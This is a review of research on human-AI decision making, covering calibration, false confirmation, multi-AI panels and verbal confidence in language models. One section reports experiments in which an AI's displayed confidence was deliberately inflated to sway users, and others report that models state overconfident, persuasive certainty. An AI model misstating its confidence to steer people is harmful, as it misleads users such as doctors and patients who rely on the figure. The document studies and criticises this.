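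Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculated how much alignment can reduce a learner's regret, which is the total value lost over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Without alignment, there are always situations in which regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$, where |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$, however many levels the AI uses.

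They then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task, where the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Perfect alignment was not necessary. But the algorithms received the right answer after every decision, so the results don't show how quickly people would learn.

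### Deliberately inflated confidence

A designer who knows how people misuse an AI's confidence could change the displayed number to compensate. Suppose someone is 70% sure of their answer and follows an AI only if its confidence is more than ten points higher. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right, they would keep their own weaker answer when shown the true number, but switch when shown a false 81%. For someone who trusts the AI too much, the designer would instead show a number lower than the true one.

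In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea on yes-or-no questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Their "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. They first had 246 people use a slider to report their confidence, and found that people moved it only about half the time after seeing the AI's advice.

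From these data, the researchers trained two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would move the slider at all, and the other predicted how far. Together they formed a simulated user on which the researchers could try out different displays. If *c* is the AI's original confidence in its suggestion and *c′* the displayed one, they used the rule

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

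A higher α exaggerates differences in confidence, and a higher β raises every number, including the lowest. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. Neither α nor β changes the suggested answer. The researchers searched for the values that gave the simulated user the best final answers, and those values produced a display with a high minimum confidence.

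In simulation, the inflated numbers raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the honest or the inflated numbers. The inflated numbers improved accuracy on nearly all tasks, most on paintings and cities. Among people in the UK, accuracy was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. With both countries combined, the improvement was statistically significant.

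Inflation had a good chance of working here because the AI was better than the people on every task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 84% of disagreements over paintings, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Under the same assumption, an AI that is right 70% of the time would be right in only 56% of its disagreements with a person who is right 65% of the time. Those were roughly the accuracies in Li and colleagues' city-photograph experiment, where an overconfident AI helped people less than a well-calibrated one. The two results are therefore compatible. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no experts and only used tasks where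 the AI generally outperformed people.

### Honesty and users who catch on

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence their AI displays can mislead users, and they say their method is not suitable for practical use. In partial defence, they suggest that people may not grasp what 70% means and that a different number could convey it better. This defence applies only to people who misread the number in the expected way. The researchers used the same rule for everyone, so anyone who already read 70% correctly would become too trusting.

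A false number can also do harm when people use it for decisions its designers didn't have in mind. A doctor may repeat the AI's confidence to a patient, or use it to decide whether to order another test. If the AI displays 96% when the true figure is 90%, the doctor may skip a worthwhile test. The cautious display in the blood-cell experiment was false too, but it is easier to justify as a training aid that people know has been altered.

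Inflating an AI's confidence may also stop working once people notice it. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same. In Li and Steyvers's later dot experiment, people learned to discount an overconfident AI's stated confidence within 50 trials. According to the fitted model, their baseline trust adjusted faster after wrong suggestions than after right ones. If a designer responded by inflating the AI's confidence further, people would presumably learn to discount that too.

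People who learn the new scale don't have to lose any information, because the rule preserves the order of the AI's confidence and therefore its sensitivity. But without enough feedback to learn it, they may come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its numbers, as people did when Li and colleagues warned them about an overconfident AI.

### Effects on the eight disagreements

Each approach changes how often the eight combinations of confidence and correctness occur. In the earlier example, a calibrated person and a calibrated AI make independent errors, and each is 60% confident on half of the questions and 90% confident on the other half. They disagree on 300 of 800 two-option questions. The table compares this AI with a more sensitive one that is equally accurate but 55% or 95% confident, and with an inflated display that shows the original AI's 60% as 80% and its 90% as 96%. In the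 table, "sure" means more than 75% confident.

| Cell | Person | AI | Original AI | More sensitive AI | Inflated display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | 48 | 54 | 0 |
| 2 | Unsure, right | Sure, wrong | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | Sure, right | Unsure, wrong | 72 | 81 | 0 |
| 4 | Sure, right | Sure, wrong | 18 | 9 | 90 |
| 5 | Sure, wrong | Unsure, right | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | Sure, wrong | Sure, right | 18 | 19 | 30 |
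| 7 | Unsure, wrong | Unsure, right | 48 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | Unsure, wrong | Sure, right | 72 | 76 | 120 |

With higher sensitivity, the AI is sure and wrong in 15 cases instead of 30 (cells 2 and 4). Someone who follows the surer party, and chooses at random when both are sure or both are unsure, would make 80 errors on average instead of 90.

Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's would change nothing here, because the AI is equally accurate whether the person is sure or unsure. It matters when the AI's accuracy differs between the two. In an earlier example, an AI displayed 80% on every scan but was right on 65% of those where the doctor was 70% sure and 95% of those where the doctor was 90% sure. After fitting, it would display 65% and 95%. With 200 scans of each kind, 49 cases would move from cell 2 to cell 1 and 39 from cell 8 to cell 7, if the AI's and doctor's errors are independent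 within each kind. A doctor who follows whichever confidence is higher would get 330 of the 400 scans right instead of 310. Half of this improvement doesn't appear in the grid, because the AI counts as "sure" at both 80% and 95%.

If the AI's confidence is inflated, it never looks unsure. In the 800 questions, the AI then looks sure in 180 more disagreements, but it is wrong in 120 of them. A person who follows the surer party would make 120 errors instead of 90. The result would be better if the AI were more accurate than the person even on its doubtful suggestions, which is more likely when it is far better at the task overall. If people learned that a displayed 80% meant 60%, they would treat those suggestions as doubtful again, and the inflation would have no effect.

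## When the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer

The grid's eight cells cover only disagreements. But a person and an AI that are each right most of the time usually give the same answer, and sometimes that answer is wrong. When an AI's wrong suggestion supports a person's wrong initial answer, researchers call this false confirmation. The person then has no disagreement to prompt them to recheck the answer, and may feel more certain of it than before.

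In *Reply to*, a response to a comment on their team's earlier study, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) give counts for 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed the lesions first alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI that explained its answers.

| Initial diagnosis and AI's suggestion | Diagnosis kept | Diagnosis changed | Wrong in the end |
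|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 795 | 58 | 7% |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 82 | 64 | 44% |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 160 | 199 | 45% |
| Both wrong | 131 | 19 | 87% |

The clinicians and the AI agreed in two-thirds of the 1,508 decisions. Clinicians corrected 55% of their mistakes when the AI contradicted them, but only 13% when it made the same mistake. False confirmations, in which the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong answer, accounted for about a third of the wrong final diagnoses (131 of 413). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of ear infections in which false confirmations made up two-thirds of the errors.

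These counts don't show that the AI's agreement caused the errors, because the clinicians might have repeated the same wrong diagnoses without it. Measuring the effect of agreement requires an experiment that randomizes when the AI agrees.

### Agreement in self-diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 81 people. Each person read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, chose again and gave a new rating. The researchers had written a recommendation for every option in advance, so the "AI" could agree with the person's first choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four. Whether the voice was human-like or machine-like made no significant difference.

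| Recommendation and response | Trials | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed | 324 | +0.96 |
| AI disagreed, person kept their diagnosis | 176 | −0.36 |
| AI disagreed, person switched | 148 | +0.24 |

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement. A few very long pauses inflate these averages, but the difference remains large in a statistical model that accounts for them. Those who switched were slightly surer of the AI's diagnosis than they had been of their own.

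The researchers did not score diagnoses as right or wrong, so they measured the effect of agreement in general, not of agreement on wrong answers. But the AI agreed in a random half of cases, so its agreement did not make an answer more likely to be right. When it agreed, people became almost a full point more confident in their answers, though they had no way of knowing that its agreement was random.

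Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the results, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. They argue that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after agreement. But this isn't true of people who switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one of three diagnoses, considers the other two equally likely, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong diagnosis at random. If the AI agrees, they should become 88% sure. If it disagrees, they should switch and be 54% sure of the new diagnosis. An unbiased person's confidence would therefore rise by 28 points after agreement and fall by only six after disagreement.

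The small drop among people who kept their diagnosis is better evidence. Someone who starts out 80% sure, with the same view of the AI, should become 95% sure if the AI agrees and 59% sure if it disagrees. In the experiment, the average fall was much smaller than the average rise. However, the people who kept their diagnosis may have been those who trusted the AI least, so they would have had little reason to lose confidence when it disagreed.

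### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The analysis covers cases where both of the expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points.

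Experts rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 on average when the AI's estimate was close to their first one and wrong in the same direction, and at 3.24 when it was more than 15 points away. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. The difference was smaller on a simpler measure, with experts moving about 55% of the way towards a close estimate and 49% towards a distant one.

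The confidence ratings come from the second round only, so the experts may have been surer about some images from the start. An image that is easy to read could make an expert confident and also lead the expert and the AI to similar estimates. The result fits the self-diagnosis experiment but is weaker evidence that agreement raised confidence.

With a ten-second timer, the experts relied on the AI more overall, and their reliance depended less on how close its estimate was to their own. The researchers had instead expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse.

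### Why people and AIs make the same mistakes

In the study by Wies and colleagues, the clinicians and the AI seem to have been wrong together more often than chance would predict. The clinicians' first diagnosis was wrong in 34% of the 1,508 decisions and the AI's in 20%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 100 decisions, but both were wrong in 150. This conflicts with Wies and colleagues' claim that the clinicians' and the AI's correctness are independent because the clinicians made their first diagnosis without the AI.

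Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) helps explain this overlap. Koriat compared people who had answered questions separately and found that the more confident of two people tends to be right on questions most people get right, and wrong on questions most people get wrong. One explanation is the cue model described earlier, in which people choose the answer that most of their cues support. A question that misleads one person will then tend to mislead another who knows similar things.

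Suppose two people answer 100 two-option questions, using five cues for each. Each cue has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer on 90 ordinary questions, but only a 30% chance on ten misleading ones. On average, the two people will both be wrong on seven of the misleading questions and about two of the ordinary ones. If they were just as accurate but their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about five of the 100 questions.

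An AI can make the same errors as a doctor because it depends on the same information. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses based on every conversation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half of them. Its only information was the patient's answers to the doctor's questions, so it could miss an important symptom if the doctor didn't ask about it.

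When the AI's main suggestions were wrong, doctors who couldn't see them still put one of the same wrong diagnoses first in about 39% of consultations. Doctors who could see the suggestions did so in 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement on wrong diagnoses would therefore have occurred without the AI's influence.

### How much agreement is worth

If a person is right with probability *h*, an AI is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, the probability that an answer they agree on is right is

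$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{ha}{ha + (1-h)(1-a)}$$

on a two-option question. Two parties who are each 90% sure and well calibrated would be right 99% of the time when they agree. Some increase in confidence after agreement is therefore reasonable, but shared errors reduce how large it should be.

In the earlier example of 400 questions, a person and an AI are each 60% sure on half of the questions and 90% sure on the other half, and each combination of confidence levels occurs 100 times. The table compares independent errors with errors that overlap more. In both cases, the person and the AI are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate.

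| Person | AI | Both wrong, independent errors | Both wrong, shared errors | Agreed answers that are right, independent errors | Agreed answers that are right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | 1 | 6 | 99% | 93% |
| Sure | Unsure | 4 | 8 | 93% | 88% |
| Unsure | Sure | 4 | 8 | 93% | 88% |
| Unsure | Unsure | 16 | 28 | 69% | 63% |
| All questions | | 25 | 50 | 90% | 83% |

The number of cases in which the person and the AI are both confident and agree on a wrong answer rises from one to six. Someone who assumes that their errors are independent would expect to be wrong about once in 82 times when both are sure and agree, but would actually be wrong about once in 15. When both are unsure, agreement should raise the person's confidence only from 60% to 63%.

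Following the more confident party leads to 70 wrong final answers on average whether errors are independent or shared, because each party's accuracy is the same in both cases. Of those 70, 25 are wrong agreements when errors are independent, and 50 are when errors are shared. So when errors are shared, more of the mistakes occur where the person has no reason to compare confidence levels.

Professionals seem to treat their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent, as radiologists did in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This would make the radiologists too sure when the AI agreed with them. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which would partly offset the mistake.

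### Advice from several AIs

People who consult several AIs face the same problem, because the AIs may share errors. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person answered 50 two-option questions about one topic: incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 questions and gave a short written explanation with each answer.

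Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. The table gives the average change:

| AIs' answers | Incomes | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to none | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Two to one | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Five to none | +0.43 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| Four to one | +0.22 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Three to two | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.14 (not significant) |

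Unanimous advice raised confidence on every topic. A single dissenter lowered it in panels of three but not in panels of five. These reactions are partly reasonable. If the AIs' errors were independent, a one-vote majority in either panel would be right 70% of the time, no better than a single AI. A three-to-none or four-to-one vote would be right 93% of the time, yet people's confidence rose clearly only after the unanimous vote.

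The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. The researchers built them all from the same 500 training examples, so their errors were probably not independent, and three matching answers were probably weaker evidence than the 93% figure implies. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research on this "spurious consensus", in which people trusted agreeing opinions even when those opinions were redundant.

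People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two topics. On incomes, they averaged 73.7% correct with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference on reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any topic.

When one member of a panel dissented, people were less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. When the majority of a panel of three wrongly contradicted them about an income, they kept their right answer 60% of the time if the panel was split, compared with 21% if it was unanimous. But when the majority was right, they corrected only 46% of their mistakes if the panel was split, compared with 90% if it was unanimous. The pattern was the same on the other two topics, and dissent did not improve people's accuracy in these disagreements.

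The confidence figures combine cases where the panel agreed with a person's initial answer and cases where it disagreed, so they don't show how much more confident people became when a unanimous panel agreed with their wrong answer.

### Which agreements to check

In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kempt and Nagel to let an AI give the second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis, with another doctor needed only when the two differ significantly. In the skin-lesion data, the second doctor would review the 505 of 1,508 decisions where the AI and the first doctor disagreed. Those include 359 of the 509 wrong first diagnoses, but not the 150 where the AI made the same wrong diagnosis.

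Jongsma and Sand argue for a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the first doctor. Another doctor would then review all 509 mistakes, but this would take about three times as much work, and the same lesions might mislead the second doctor too.

Confidence could help narrow the search for wrong agreements. In the 400-question example with shared errors, the person and the AI agree on 300 questions, and 50 of those agreements are wrong. Both are unsure on 76 of the 300, including 28 of the 50 wrong ones, so reviewing about a quarter of the agreements would cover more than half of the shared mistakes. The person would have to record their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, because agreement could make an unsure person sure. The review would still miss the six cases where both were sure and wrong.

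## Language models that state their certainty in words

A chatbot built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, can give its confidence as a percentage if asked, but it normally answers in sentences. Someone who asks whether a mole needs a biopsy may be told "It's probably harmless", or may get three assured paragraphs about what harmless moles look like. They have to infer the AI's confidence from the answer's wording, length and reasoning.

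People also often ask a chatbot before they have their own answer, so there is no initial disagreement to sort into the eight cells and no self-confidence to compare with the AI's confidence.

### What readers take from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal estimate of whether its answer was right with readers' estimates. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions with short answers.

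A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the exam questions, the researchers took the probability of the letter the model chose, relative to the other three. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Readers never saw these probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

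The table shows how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC (0.5 is chance):

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations gave readers very little of this information.

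Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers wanted an even spread of internal confidence, so they included more low-confidence answers than a model would normally give, and GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone with a realistic idea of a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

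### Wording and length

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in certainty and length. The model first wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34.

Readers took the wording seriously, and each step from "not sure" to "sure" raised their estimates. Longer explanations also raised them, although they didn't help readers to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference. (Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, so a reader who believed "I am sure" was often believing a false signal.)

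Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from the same data where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. For all three models, readers in this subset were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers than readers of the ordinary explanations. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, which would make the benefit larger.

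The better estimates did not lead to better answers. After reading the AI's answer to an exam question, people chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

Doubting one answer is a reason to choose the other on a two-option question, but often not a reason to switch when there are four options. If the AI's answer has a 39% chance of being right, the other three share 61%, or about 20% each on average. A reader who rightly doubts the AI's answer should still keep it unless they know something that favours a particular alternative. Their doubt is more useful if they can look up the answer or ask someone else.

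Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the internal numbers warrant. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the training may reward persuasive text. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### How well models rate their own answers

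Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is a good guide to whether the model is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for numerical confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

This overconfidence varied by task. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance test, where they got only 59% right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs in people. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

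To isolate the effect, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age. The models also stated the probability that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average, when the true probability was about 10%. For 20 years, they stated 81%, when the true probability was 92%.

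The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A value near 0 means that a model's confidence fell about as fast as its chance of being right, and a value near 1 means that it hardly reacted to difficulty:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average probability of being right | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
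| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 55% | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 54% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 53% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 48% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

The first five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were barely better than the others at guessing ages, but their confidence was much more accurate. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

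Users therefore could not correct every answer by subtracting the nine-point gap between 88% and 79%. They would still trust answers to hard questions too much, and they would doubt answers to easy questions too much. With a different mix of questions, the same models could have been underconfident overall.

Michael and colleagues asked for numbers and excluded 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. Their results therefore don't show how well a model's ordinary wording tracks its accuracy.

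Even with perfect calibration, it would be hard to decide when a chatbot should hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time but has a well-calibrated confidence signal. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would require withholding more than half of its right answers.

Suppose this model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. After the cut, it gives fewer than 375 right answers and about 20 wrong ones. The cut removes about 230 wrong answers and more than 375 right ones. If the model gave those answers with "I'm not sure" instead of withholding them, all the right ones would be mismatches, and readers might reject many of them.

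### Answers in the model's own name

How a chatbot conversation is set up can also affect the confidence a model states. The model receives the conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

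They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ran a further check on GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 18.1 | 11.2 |
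| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The researchers supplied these answers themselves, inserting all four options of each exam question in turn. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and a model's confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and still between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

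Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is, which improved calibration. Most of the options in the exam questions were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would improve calibration even if the models got no better at recognising mistakes. But calibration also tended to improve on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, which had no list of mostly wrong options. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is asking it to rate its own answer, and might get a more cautious reply by presenting the answer as their own.

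The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot had a larger effect than the message format. In the six open models, it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. This fits the idea that training on people's preferences rewards sounding sure. But the training has several stages, and the comparison doesn't show which of them increased the calibration error.

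Anthropic and OpenAI have both addressed this problem in written guidance for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats being calibrated as a component of honesty, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025). An early version listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, as Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, and OpenAI has since revised the document. Both documents describe the developers' aims but don't measure how well the models meet them.

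### Showing which parts are doubtful

A long answer may be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing people which parts of an answer are doubtful helps them. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding, but they did not give an initial answer.

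One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, and the third saw a score for each reasoning step. The fourth saw red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

| Display | Wrong final answers when the AI was right | Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Confidence in own final answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
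| None | 17% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 23% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 18% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 11% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

No display significantly improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty display (73% against 67%), both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two kinds of score made people less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident, so the displays may have provided little useful warning. The three displays also used different measures of uncertainty, so it is hard to say how much the level of detail mattered.

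People who saw a score for each step opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the display let people judge the answer without outside sources, but there is no sign in the participants' accuracy that they judged it better.

Across all groups, people rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 and in the AI's at 3.41. This gap doesn't necessarily mean they trusted themselves more than the AI, because it could come from people whose final answer was the opposite of the AI's. The surer those people were of their own answer, the less confidence they should have had in the AI's. People who ended up with the AI's answer should have been equally confident in both, because the two answers were the same.

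Participants agreed with the AI on about 68% of questions. If they always rated their own answer at 4.21, and rated the AI's answer at 4.21 when it matched theirs and 1.79 when it didn't, their average confidence in the AI would be 3.44, almost exactly what the researchers found. A rating of 1.79 is as far below the middle of the scale as 4.21 is above it.

The same analysis suggests that a score for each step narrowed the gap, partly by raising confidence in the AI. The role of confidence is doubtful, because the researchers' planned analysis found no significant difference in confidence between the groups, and the group with a score for each step had the lowest average confidence.

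### Scores and reasons in a quiz

People who know a subject well may use a language model's confidence differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. For each question, the team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. The 16 AIs in the tournament used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

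Teams were right on 43% of their initial answers and 82% of their final ones. In about half of the cases, they started with no answer or with one they had little confidence in, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time.

When the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score worked about as well as chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Choosing the more confident answer works only if everyone uses the same scale for confidence. Different developers had built these AIs, so their scales may have differed.

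The players seem to have noticed that the confidence scores were of little help. A researcher who watched recordings of the games found that teams cited the scores in only 2.2% of their decisions about whether to revise an answer. Those decisions were right 52% of the time, though teams may have looked at the scores mainly when they had no better evidence.

Explanations gave teams more information, but teams didn't always look at the most useful parts. The best signs that an AI was right were coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed it understood the question. Players were more likely to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked among the best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether players chose its explanation.

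In one case, an AI agreed with the players' initial answer and displayed 95% confidence, while another AI disagreed and displayed 80%. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct, because that AI cited the text of the question. However, nobody varied the explanations at random, and an AI may give better explanations on questions that are easier for it.

### Working from a chatbot's draft

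When someone asks a chatbot for a plan or a report, there is often no single answer to accept or reject. In the event-planning experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people asked for the language model's plan for 81% of events. More than half of the plans they then submitted had over 80% text similarity to the AI's. The researchers had removed an important step from the AI's plans. Of the plans people submitted after asking for the AI's, 15% included that step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who had declined help.

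People who decline help may be better planners, so a second experiment assigned the help at random. Each of 300 people planned four events, and about half of them received the AI's plan for the second and third. Their plans covered more of the steps in a reference answer than the other people's plans did (56% against 44%), but fewer of the three steps that the researchers had removed from the AI's plan (18% against 25%). Seeing the AI's plan apparently made people less likely to think of the steps it lacked.

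The paper concludes that receiving advice also raises people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is thin. Average self-confidence after planning was no higher with the AI's help than without it. The help only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning (p = 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold), so those who started out unsure ended up slightly surer than they would have been without help, and those who started out sure ended up slightly less sure. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the two groups were equally confident. People did carry over some of the AI's confidence in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but they had seen it displayed as a number on 40 profiles, whereas the people in this study had only read two plans.

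People may also misjudge how well they did with the AI's help. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve law-school logic problems. In the first, 246 people scored about three points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about four. Low scorers usually overrate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared with the AI's help, perhaps because everyone's score then depended partly on the same AI, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak solvers.
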